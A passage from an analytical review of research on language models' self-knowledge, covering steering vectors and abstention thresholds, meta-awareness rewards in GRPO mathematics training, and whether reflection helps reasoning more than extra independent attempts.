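Steering vectors also have more general problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Strong steering can make a model's writing worse, and vectors often transfer poorly to prompts unlike those used to build them. In tests with 36 datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the examples used to build a vector differed in a consistent direction, and also when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector.

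Steering shifted Gemma's abstention rate by nearly 60 percentage points, so the unreliability of steering vectors is no reason to doubt that it had an effect. It is more of a reason to doubt that the result would hold for other prompts, since the team used the same prompt to build the vector and to apply it. Braun also found that different wordings of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but changed the same behaviour about equally well. A vector's success in changing a behaviour therefore doesn't show that it represents the intended concept. It would be useful to compare Gemma's vector with one of the same size built by contrasting cautious and bold instructions on questions where its confidence was equal. If that vector changed abstention just as much, the original result would be weaker evidence about confidence.

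### Telling the models when to abstain

The prompt in Phases 2 and 3 also makes abstentions ambiguous. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and advised the model to be safe, although every question did have a correct answer. A model might therefore have abstained because it judged that the right answer was missing from the options, not because it doubted its own knowledge.

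The Phase 4 prompt left out this warning. It told the models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated threshold. Otherwise they should choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The team varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Higher thresholds made the models abstain more, and confidence from Phase 1 still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size. The link between confidence and abstention therefore doesn't depend on the warning about missing answers. Kumaran's follow-up also found much the same results with a neutral prompt that omitted a cautionary clause.

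In Phase 4, the team changed the rule for using confidence and showed that instructions can change how often a model abstains. They didn't change confidence itself, so the evidence for its contribution is again correlational. The causal claim about confidence rests on the steering experiments.

The models also followed the rule only loosely. A model with 80% confidence should answer when the threshold is below 80% and abstain when it is above. The fitted curves give the threshold at which each model abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%.

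| Model | Threshold at which it abstained half the time |
|---|---|
| Following the rule exactly | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |

Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This was a reasonable way to study the behaviour once it appeared, but Gemma's results in Phase 4 are weak evidence of how it would respond to an ordinary instruction.

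### What abstaining is worth

Even if steering had changed only Gemma's confidence, that wouldn't show that self-knowledge improves performance. Steering a model toward high confidence makes it more willing to give both its right and its wrong answers. Better self-knowledge would mean more confidence in its right answers and less in its wrong ones, which is what type-2 sensitivity measures.

The published results for Gemma show how much the verdict depends on the measure of performance. Per 100 questions, they work out as follows.

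| | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 33.5 | 93.0 |
| Right | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right minus wrong | 6.1 | 6.8 |

Steering the model toward high confidence made it answer more questions, and about half of the additional answers were right. The number of right answers more than doubled, but accuracy among the answered questions fell, and the gap between the number of right and wrong answers stayed almost the same.

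When steered toward high confidence, Gemma answered many questions it would otherwise have declined, and those were probably harder for it. The fall in accuracy among answered questions therefore doesn't show that steering made the model worse at choosing between options. To find out whether steering affects the choice itself, researchers could apply it with no option to abstain and count the right answers.

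A simpler example separates the value of self-knowledge from the effect of answering fewer questions. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns nothing, so answering everything scores 20. If the model can partly tell which of its answers are wrong, it might abstain on 30 questions and give 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, scoring 38. Abstaining on 30 questions at random would leave 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones on average, for a score of 14. The improvement therefore comes from self-knowledge, since abstaining at random lowers the score.

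On an ordinary accuracy test, where abstaining counts as a wrong answer, the same self-knowledge lowers the score from 60 to 54, even though the model knows as much as before. Wrong answers carry no extra penalty, so the model should answer every question, even when it is unsure.

More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model's chance of being right is *p*. Answering then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

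*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three, the threshold rises to 75%. A threshold like GPT-4o's 77% in Phase 2 would suit a test with a still larger penalty, provided the model's confidence is accurate.

Applying the one-point penalty to the results of Phases 1 and 2 shows that a model can act on its confidence and score lower as a result.

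| Model | Right in Phase 1 | Right in Phase 2 | Wrong in Phase 2 | Score when forced to answer | Score when free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 31.6 | 24.0 |

Gemma's last score is uncertain because the team also reports that the model answered 68.8% of the questions. If that figure is correct, the percentages for wrong answers and abstentions may have been swapped, and the score should be 14.4.

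Three of the four models would have scored higher by answering every question. GPT-4o would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, assuming that the option to abstain didn't change its accuracy on the questions it answered. Its confidence was informative, but it abstained far too often for this scoring rule. The penalty for an error would have to exceed about 1.5 points for GPT-4o's abstentions to raise its score, and about 1.9 points for DeepSeek's. The prompt had told the models to be careful, so their caution isn't necessarily a mistake.

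The value of self-knowledge also depends on what a model can do after it abstains. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a specialist takes the 30 declined questions and gets them all right. Together, the model and the specialist get 84 right, compared with 60 for the model alone. The Phase 4 prompt offered such help, but the trial ended when the model asked for it. No phase let a model rework a question when it was unsure, which could have produced more right answers without outside help.

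## Rewarding a model for predicting its own results in mathematics training

The abstention experiments tested whether trained models use their confidence. Self-knowledge might also make training more effective. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, trained models both to solve mathematics problems and to predict how their own attempts would turn out. These models became better at mathematics than models trained only to solve problems. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, concludes that better meta-awareness, meaning a closer match between a model's predictions and its results, "directly translates to improved accuracy".

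The team revised the paper in June 2026 under the title *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*. The revised method is called MAPR, and the original was called MASA.

### How the training works

Both versions build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which also appeared in the ESMA experiments. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) traces it to DeepSeekMath, an earlier project on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The program then works out how far each solution was above or below the group's average:

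*advantage* = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

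MAPR also gives the model each problem with a second prompt, which asks for three predictions instead of a solution: the share of the model's attempts that will be right (the pass rate), the length of the solution, and the mathematical concepts needed. Each prediction earns a reward between 0 and 1.

*pass-rate reward* = 0.01^|predicted rate − actual rate|

*length reward* = 1 if the predicted length lies between those of the shortest and longest right solutions, otherwise 0

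*concept reward* = (named concepts that appear in more right than wrong solutions) / (all named concepts)

The reward for predicting the pass rate is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0.63 for an error of 0.1 and 0.1 for an error of 0.5. Concepts already mentioned in the problem don't count. The three rewards are averaged, and GRPO compares the predictions for a problem with one another, as it does with the solutions.

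The model generates its solutions and predictions from separate prompts, so it can't use its predictions while solving a problem. Any benefit has to come from changes to the model's weights, the internal numbers that both tasks share.

### How large the gains are

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks in the revised paper.

| Model | GRPO | MAPR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
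| Qwen3-4B | 42.49 | 49.48 | 6.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.23 | 55.71 | 4.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.80 | 60.57 | 3.77 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which look larger than absolute gains. They report a gain of 13.04% for the 4B model, but the gain calculated from its two averages is about 16%. They also report a gain of 83% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, where accuracy rose from 11.77% to 21.56%. This means the model solved about three more of the competition's 30 problems.

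The gains were smaller in the first version, at 3.16 points for the 8B model and 1.39 for the 14B model. Plain GRPO scores hardly changed between versions, so nearly all of the increase came from higher scores for the models with the added task.

### The case for a causal effect

The comparison with GRPO tests an intervention, unlike AwarenessBench, which compares finished models. Both conditions start from the same model and use the same problems and learning algorithm, so differences in model size or original training data can't explain the gain. The added task also needs no outside material, because its rewards depend only on the model's own attempts and the answer key that GRPO already uses.

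The first version also includes a manipulation check, in which the added task brought the models' predictions closer to their actual results. The task also helped with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards problems on which every attempt gets the same result, raising the 8B model's average from 45.98 to 48.56.

This is good evidence that adding the prediction task improves accuracy, but weaker evidence that self-knowledge is responsible, because the task also gives the model other kinds of practice. Kim and colleagues did not include an active control in which a model does an equal amount of extra work that isn't about itself.

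### Why the awareness score rises with accuracy

To link the gain to awareness more directly, the team compared pairs of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Differences in awareness were closely associated with differences in accuracy, while the number of training steps seemed to matter little. This analysis is observational, so a common cause could explain the association.

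The association would appear even if the model's predictions never improved, because the rewards, like the knowledge-boundary score in AwarenessBench, depend partly on the accuracy of the model's answers. Suppose a model always predicts a pass rate of 0.8. When it gets 40% of its attempts right, its prediction error is 0.4 and its pass-rate reward is about 0.16. When it later gets 70% right, the error is 0.1 and the reward is about 0.63. Its measured awareness roughly quadruples, although its prediction stays the same.

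The length reward also depends on accuracy. It is always zero when no solution is right. In the published code it is zero with exactly one right solution too, because the prediction has to fall strictly between the shortest and the longest. As the number of right solutions grows, so does the range that earns a reward. Suppose the model knows only what lengths are typical of its right solutions, and picks one of those at random. If *n* solutions are right, the chance that its prediction falls inside the range is

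(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

That is 0.60 with four right solutions and 0.75 with seven.

The concept reward can change even more abruptly. The code adds one point for each right solution that contains a concept and subtracts one for each wrong solution that does. Suppose the model names "equation", and the word appears in all ten of its solutions. If four are right and six are wrong, the total is −2 and the word gets no credit. If seven are right and three are wrong, the total is +4 and the word gets full credit, even though it is no more typical of right solutions than before.

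| Reward for unchanged predictions | 4 of 10 solutions right | 7 of 10 solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Concepts | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.79 |

If the model always predicted 0.2 instead, its pass-rate reward would fall, but the other two rewards would still increase. A fairer awareness score would use a measure like type-2 sensitivity for the predicted pass rates. For concepts, it would compare how often a concept appears in right solutions with how often it appears in wrong ones.

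#### Comparing awareness with training steps

The comparison with training steps has a further problem, because the two slopes are in different units. One is the change in accuracy per unit of awareness, and the other is the change per training step. Even a gain of only 0.02 points per step would add up to more than 6 points over the 314 steps of the first version's training run.

Kim and colleagues also used a method that doesn't depend on units. They fitted a linear formula for the improvement in accuracy, adding the three awareness scores and the training step in every possible order, and averaged how much each one improved the fit. The concept score accounted for more than two thirds of the explained variation, and the training step for almost none.

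A linear formula may underestimate the effect of training, though. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose quickly and then levelled off, and a straight line fits such a curve poorly. The method also does not remove the built-in link between accuracy and the awareness scores.

In an appendix to the revised paper, the team reports that the model's predictions of length and difficulty shifted around the time its accuracy rose quickly. They take this to imply that better calibration causes the gain in performance. But the timing is equally consistent with better performance improving calibration, or with training changing both at once.

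### Naming concepts is partly mathematics

The concept score had the strongest association with accuracy, but it has the least to do with self-knowledge. For example, a problem might ask how many ways there are to climb ten stairs, taking one or two at a time. The model's right solutions might use a recurrence, which builds each answer from the previous two, while its wrong solutions list the cases by hand and miss some. Rewarding the model for naming "recurrence" teaches it which method suits the problem, which a mathematics teacher could do without ever seeing the model's work.

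In the first version, concepts associated with correct solutions earlier in training became more common in correct solutions later. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the predictions influence how the model solves problems. That may be so, but the model could be transferring mathematical knowledge from one task to the other.

In the revised paper, an experiment with hints supports this explanation. When the 8B model trained with plain GRPO received hints containing concepts named by MAPR, its average rose from 51.23 to about 54.06. This gain is roughly 63% of the difference between GRPO and MAPR, even though the model had no training in self-prediction. The result shows that the concepts can help a model whose self-knowledge hasn't changed. It doesn't prove that MAPR's own gain came from concepts, because a hint in a prompt works differently from a change in the weights.

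The predictions of pass rate and length are better candidates for self-knowledge, because the right answer depends on which model is making the attempt. But the right answer also depends on how hard the problem is, and Moran and Whiting's results suggest that different models judge difficulty in much the same way. A control model trained to predict another model's results would help to separate self-knowledge from judgments of difficulty.

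### More training signal

MAPR models also produce more output for each problem. In the first version, the model wrote 16 predictions alongside its 16 solutions. The predictions were only about 36% as long as the solutions on average. In the revised version, predictions make up 15.5% of the tokens (the pieces of text the model produces).

A modest number of extra tokens probably doesn't explain the seven-point gain by itself, since even doubling the number of solutions per problem does little. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) varied the number of attempts per problem in GRPO training on programming, and final accuracy was 15.6% with 8 attempts, 15.3% with 12 and 15.4% with 16. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* likewise found diminishing returns from larger groups in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

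However, predictions provide a different kind of feedback than additional solutions would. When all 16 solutions are right, the model learns nothing from the problem under plain GRPO, but some of its predictions of length or concepts may still be better than others. Training on those differences could improve how the model represents problems in general. The lay summary of *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* credits the method with a "richer training signal", which fits this explanation. A second task such as sorting problems by topic might also provide a richer signal, without asking the model anything about itself.

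#### Using the predictions to save time

The first version includes a faster variant in which the model's predictions directly control its training. After 120 steps, the model makes its predictions before it attempts each problem. The program skips problems that the model consistently predicts it will always or never solve, cuts off solutions at twice the predicted length, and uses the predicted concepts as hints.

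Training the 8B model this way took 34.9 hours instead of 52.5, while its average on four of the benchmarks fell slightly, from 56.11 to 55.67. This uses self-prediction more directly than any part of the main method, since the predictions determine where the model's effort goes. But an outside program that estimated difficulty equally well could presumably save as much time.

### Sensitivity to settings and chance

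One ablation in the revised paper makes the size of the gain uncertain. It changed the base of the pass-rate reward from 0.01 to 0.005, which penalises prediction errors slightly more, so a prediction off by 0.1 earns 0.59 instead of 0.63. The 4B model's average then fell from 49.48 to 43.65, only 1.16 points above plain GRPO.

It is unclear why such a small change would remove five sixths of the benefit of self-knowledge. The method may be very sensitive to its settings, or the difference may partly reflect chance. Two training runs with identical settings can produce models of different accuracy, because each run samples different solutions. Kim and colleagues report a margin of error, but it comes from testing each trained model 32 times, so it covers only the variation in one model's answers. They report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the outcome of training varies.

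If chance explains part of the gap between 43.65 and 49.48, it may also explain part of the gap between 42.49 and 49.48. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since MAPR did better at all three model sizes. Repeating each condition with several random seeds would give a much better estimate of the effect.

### Results outside mathematics

The team also tested the 14B model on 13 benchmarks of logic, science and programming, none of which were part of its training. The model with the added task scored higher on every one. The gains averaged about 0.9 points and ranged from 0.03 on a school science test to 3.18 on ProntoQA, a logic test.

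These results make it unlikely that the model only learned habits specific to competition mathematics. But the 13 gains aren't independent evidence, because they all come from comparing the same two trained models. If one training run happened to go well, its model could do better on every test. The published figures are also identical in both versions of the paper, even though the 14B model's mathematics average rose from 58.08 to 60.57 between them, so they may describe the earlier model rather than the one trained with MAPR.

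Transfer to other subjects isn't evidence for self-knowledge over skill at naming concepts. In another appendix, the team asked a model, without training it further, to name the concepts needed for programming and science questions, and it gave relevant ones such as "hash map" and "Grignard reactions". A general habit of identifying the right method could help in all these subjects. Improvements in predicting pass rates may transfer less well, since Yax and colleagues found that models trained to predict their accuracy did so reliably only on questions close to the training data.

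### Similar methods from 2026

No independent replication of MAPR seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other teams have tried related methods. The strongest support for a benefit comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained some models with GRPO to solve mathematics problems, and trained others only to judge whether their own solutions were right, with no reward for solving the problems. The table shows the models' accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and how much each kind of training changed their ability to judge solutions.

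| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Change in judging after training to solve | Change in judging after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | +0.4 points | +16.7 points |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | −4.6 points | +5.9 points |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | +4.4 points | +5.0 points |

Training models to judge improved their mathematics about as much as training them to solve. It also led to shorter solutions, and the 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens. The team concludes that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging to the same degree. That holds for the two smaller models, but in the 7B model both kinds of training improved judging by nearly the same amount.

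This experiment avoids some of MAPR's problems, because the judging task replaced practice at solving instead of adding to it. But judging solutions is also practice at mathematics, and the model learns from the feedback which answers to the training problems are right, much as it would in ordinary training. The judging scores in the table also come from solutions written by a different model, so at least part of the improvement was in a general ability to check mathematics. To test whether it matters that the solutions are the model's own, Chen and colleagues would need a comparison group that learned to judge another model's work on the same problems.

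*Metacognition as Reward* (2026) mixes awareness with subject skill even more explicitly. Each training problem comes with a list of the knowledge needed to solve it, and part of the model's "metacognitive" reward depends on identifying that knowledge. A model could earn this part of the reward through strong subject knowledge, without any information about its own abilities.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with a method that rewards self-judgement without asking for any concepts. Models were trained to state confidence that matched the consistency of their answers, and they also had to rate how well they had done this. When an answer was above average on the main goal, an accurate self-rating gave it extra weight in training. The comparison models had the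 same kind of reinforcement learning without the extra weight.

| Model | Match between confidence and consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with it | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the extra weight | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, with it | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Rewarding accurate self-ratings improved how the models expressed confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, as it did for the smallest model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. This fits the view that MAPR's gain depends on the mathematical content of its predictions. However, the models practised on trivia questions, where self-knowledge can do little to improve accuracy, so the same reward might have more effect in mathematics.

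## Self-checking during reasoning: reflection or extra attempts?

MAPR's predictions couldn't help the model while it was solving a problem. Many models do comment on their own work mid-solution, writing something like "wait, that can't be right" before they try another method. If such comments help a model catch its mistakes, awareness improves performance during reasoning. But a model that stops to reconsider also writes more text and often gets a second attempt, and either could raise its score without any self-monitoring.

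### Reflection with and without outside feedback

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model attempt a task, write a comment on what went wrong and try again with the comment in its context. The method solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80% for a single attempt by GPT-4.

The model had help finding its failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried the questions it got wrong. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them and reported the failures.

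Shinn and colleagues separated the tests from the reflection in an ablation on 50 difficult problems in the Rust programming language.

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Reflection helped only when combined with the tests. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the model couldn't tell when a program was already right, and kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference comes from four problems, so the ablation is weak evidence on its own.

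In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much such gains depend on outside information. They had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

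| Model and task | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The model's score can't fall, because the answer key prevents it from changing right answers, so even random guessing looks like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each. A model that starts at 75.8% and twice replaces its wrong answers with a random option it hasn't tried will reach 87.9% on average, nearly as high as GPT-3.5 scored with its critiques.

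Some earlier gains came instead from an unclear first prompt. In one task, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use them all. The model's score rose from 44% to 67% after feedback that pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

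Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking them to reflect evidently didn't give them that ability, so the experiments can't show what accurate self-monitoring would contribute.

The models of 2023 reflected because a prompt told them to, but newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers, often check and restart their work unprompted. Although reflection isn't rewarded directly, training makes any habit more common if it tends to appear in successful attempts. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as often ineffective, but notes that other teams now train models directly to correct themselves. The failures of prompted models therefore don't settle whether a trained habit of checking is useful.

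### How much extra attempts are worth

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. It attempts each question three times, independently, and a program takes the majority answer. The majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, taking the majority answer from three independent attempts raises its accuracy to 64.8% without any reflection. A model that answers, criticises its answer and answers again also uses three calls. If this raises its accuracy from 60% to 64%, the critique looks helpful, but a majority vote would have done slightly better with the same computing.

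Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If all three attempts succeed or fail together on half of the questions, the vote gets only 62.4% right. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In its main example, voting beats a single longer attempt that uses the same amount of compute when the correlation between attempts is 0 or 0.2, but loses when it is 0.5 or 0.8. Voting does better than the simple formula predicts when the wrong answers differ, because the right answer can then win without a majority.

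Huang and colleagues applied this kind of control to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On grade-school mathematics, a debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. A vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

More recent comparisons also tend to favour extra attempts without reflection. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Reflexion and a similar method perform worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting beat repeated revision on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It also found that telling models "Please re-answer" worked better than asking them to look for problems in their solutions and improve them. Since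 both prompts gave the model another attempt, the main difference was the request for self-criticism, which didn't improve the results.

Revision can be more efficient than independent attempts when a model gets outside feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave models up to five attempts at programming problems and showed them the error messages each time. Three of the four models did at least as well as with five independent attempts and used fewer tokens, though the two conditions also differed in temperature. In *ReAPO* (2026), a verifier told a small model when its first attempt had failed. Independent attempts were slightly better when there were only a few, but with more attempts, the model given feedback needed about 1.7 times fewer responses.

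There are also problems on which voting can't replace reflection. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) prompted models to reconsider several times and estimated their success rate after each round. On some problems, the rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100%. At a success rate below 5%, the right answer would rarely win a vote among independent attempts. On other problems, reconsidering made no difference or lowered the rate. The models could also reason further during these rounds, so the large gains may come more from that than from noticing a mistake.

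### Teaching a model to check and backtrack

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed how often a model checked its work, then trained it with reinforcement learning and measured how much it improved.

The experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

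Qwen had shown four behaviours more often than Llama from the start: checking results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This is only a correlation, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their original training text. So Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that used chosen behaviours. They briefly trained Llama on 1,000 of these examples, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

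| Llama's priming examples | Countdown score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| All four behaviours | as good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | about the same as with correct solutions |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | about 30–35% |
| Empty reasoning | about 30–35% |

The filler examples test whether Llama had only learned to write longer answers. It apparently hadn't, because extra length without the behaviours brought little or no gain.

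A harder problem is that examples of good checking are usually also examples of good mathematics, so a model trained on them may improve because it learned the mathematics. MAPR has this weakness. The wrong solutions address it, because Llama couldn't have learned correct Countdown solutions from examples that all ended in failure, yet it gained as much from them as from correct ones. Few other designs separate self-monitoring from task knowledge this well.

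The separation isn't complete, because a model can still learn a good deal about the game from a failed solution. An attempt that ends at 31 instead of 32 may contain correct arithmetic, legal moves and a sensible order for trying combinations. A further control would use ordinary working of the same length, with no checking or backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues came close to this in another experiment. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours, rewrote both groups in the same format and trained separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the behaviours did about as well as Qwen, while the other copy improved only a little. The two groups of pages may have differed in other ways, but both contained real mathematics, unlike the filler.

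#### Awareness or a search procedure

It is less clear that the behaviours involve awareness. A model checks a Countdown attempt by comparing the result with the target, which doesn't require it to estimate its own reliability. A short program could try every combination, reject the failures and stop at the first success. Keeping track of one's own failed attempts might count as a minimal form of awareness in the functional sense, but it is much less than knowing which of one's answers are likely to be wrong without a target to compare them with.

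Two details of the study favour the simpler interpretation. For one set of examples, Claude had instructions to backtrack but never to verify an answer, and priming with backtracking alone still worked. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. It must still have recognised the right one, so some checking remained, but it no longer needed to write out its assessments.

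Gandhi and colleagues counted how often the behaviours occurred, not how accurate they were, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the model was reflecting or just making extra attempts. A model with useful self-monitoring should backtrack more often from wrong steps than from right ones. A stricter test would be to prime a model on Countdown and then check whether it catches more errors in tasks where mistakes are harder to see.

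Even if the behaviours help a model learn, they may not be the best way to use computing once it has learned. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared backtracking with independent attempts using the same amount of computing. Backtracking did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

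In over 90% of the reflections, the answer stayed the same or stayed correct. In most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

If 90% of a model's first answers are right, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them, so the 90% figure is not as bad as it sounds. How often the model corrects its wrong answers matters more. In smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on long solutions, a wrong answer was followed by a right one at the next try only about 4% to 6% of the time. The reasoning models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, while good self-monitoring should produce the opposite.

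Kang and colleagues then stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The share of wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so continuing had removed about a fifth of the errors. That is a useful contribution, although the program that detected answers may sometimes have stopped the model too early. It would again be fair to compare this benefit with that of extra attempts. Two full solutions use roughly as many tokens as three that stop at the first answer, so researchers could compare the accuracy of these two approaches.

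#### Reflection as training material

Reflection seems to matter more in a model's training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models on sets of correct solutions, cut off after the first answer in one set, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest solutions than on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and better reflection for only 0.3.

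The same pattern appeared in two other models after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) likewise found that training models to backtrack on Countdown improved their results even when they did not backtrack during the test.

One explanation is that the models learned to monitor themselves before committing to an answer. Kang and colleagues wouldn't have counted such checks as reflection, because their definition begins only after the first complete answer. Their explanation is that solutions with more reflection show a model several ways to solve the same problem, in which case the benefit would be ordinary task skill. They also varied the share of training examples in which reflection fixed a mistake, from none to all, and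 found no consistent effect on accuracy or on the models' ability to correct themselves. This suggests the models weren't learning correction from the examples. It doesn't contradict Gandhi's result, because even the examples without a corrected mistake contained plenty of checking.

A model may also write reflective text that has little effect on its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each step of a model's reasoning influenced its final prediction. In Kimi-K2.6, more than 30% of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no influence. Not all of those steps are self-checks, but the result suggests that we shouldn't treat the words "let me check" as evidence that a check took place.

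### Changing course and being made to reconsider

Some reflection happens before a model reaches an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million solutions for moments when a model switched strategies. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found such switches in about 6.31% of the solutions.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions were right 2.57% of the time when they included a change of strategy and 16.44% of the time when they didn't. This comparison is misleading because it combines three very different tasks.

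| Task | Solutions with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

More than 80% of the strategy changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The task was therefore a cause of both the frequent changes and the low accuracy. In crosswords, changing strategy was associated with better results, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in comparisons of attempts at the same clue.

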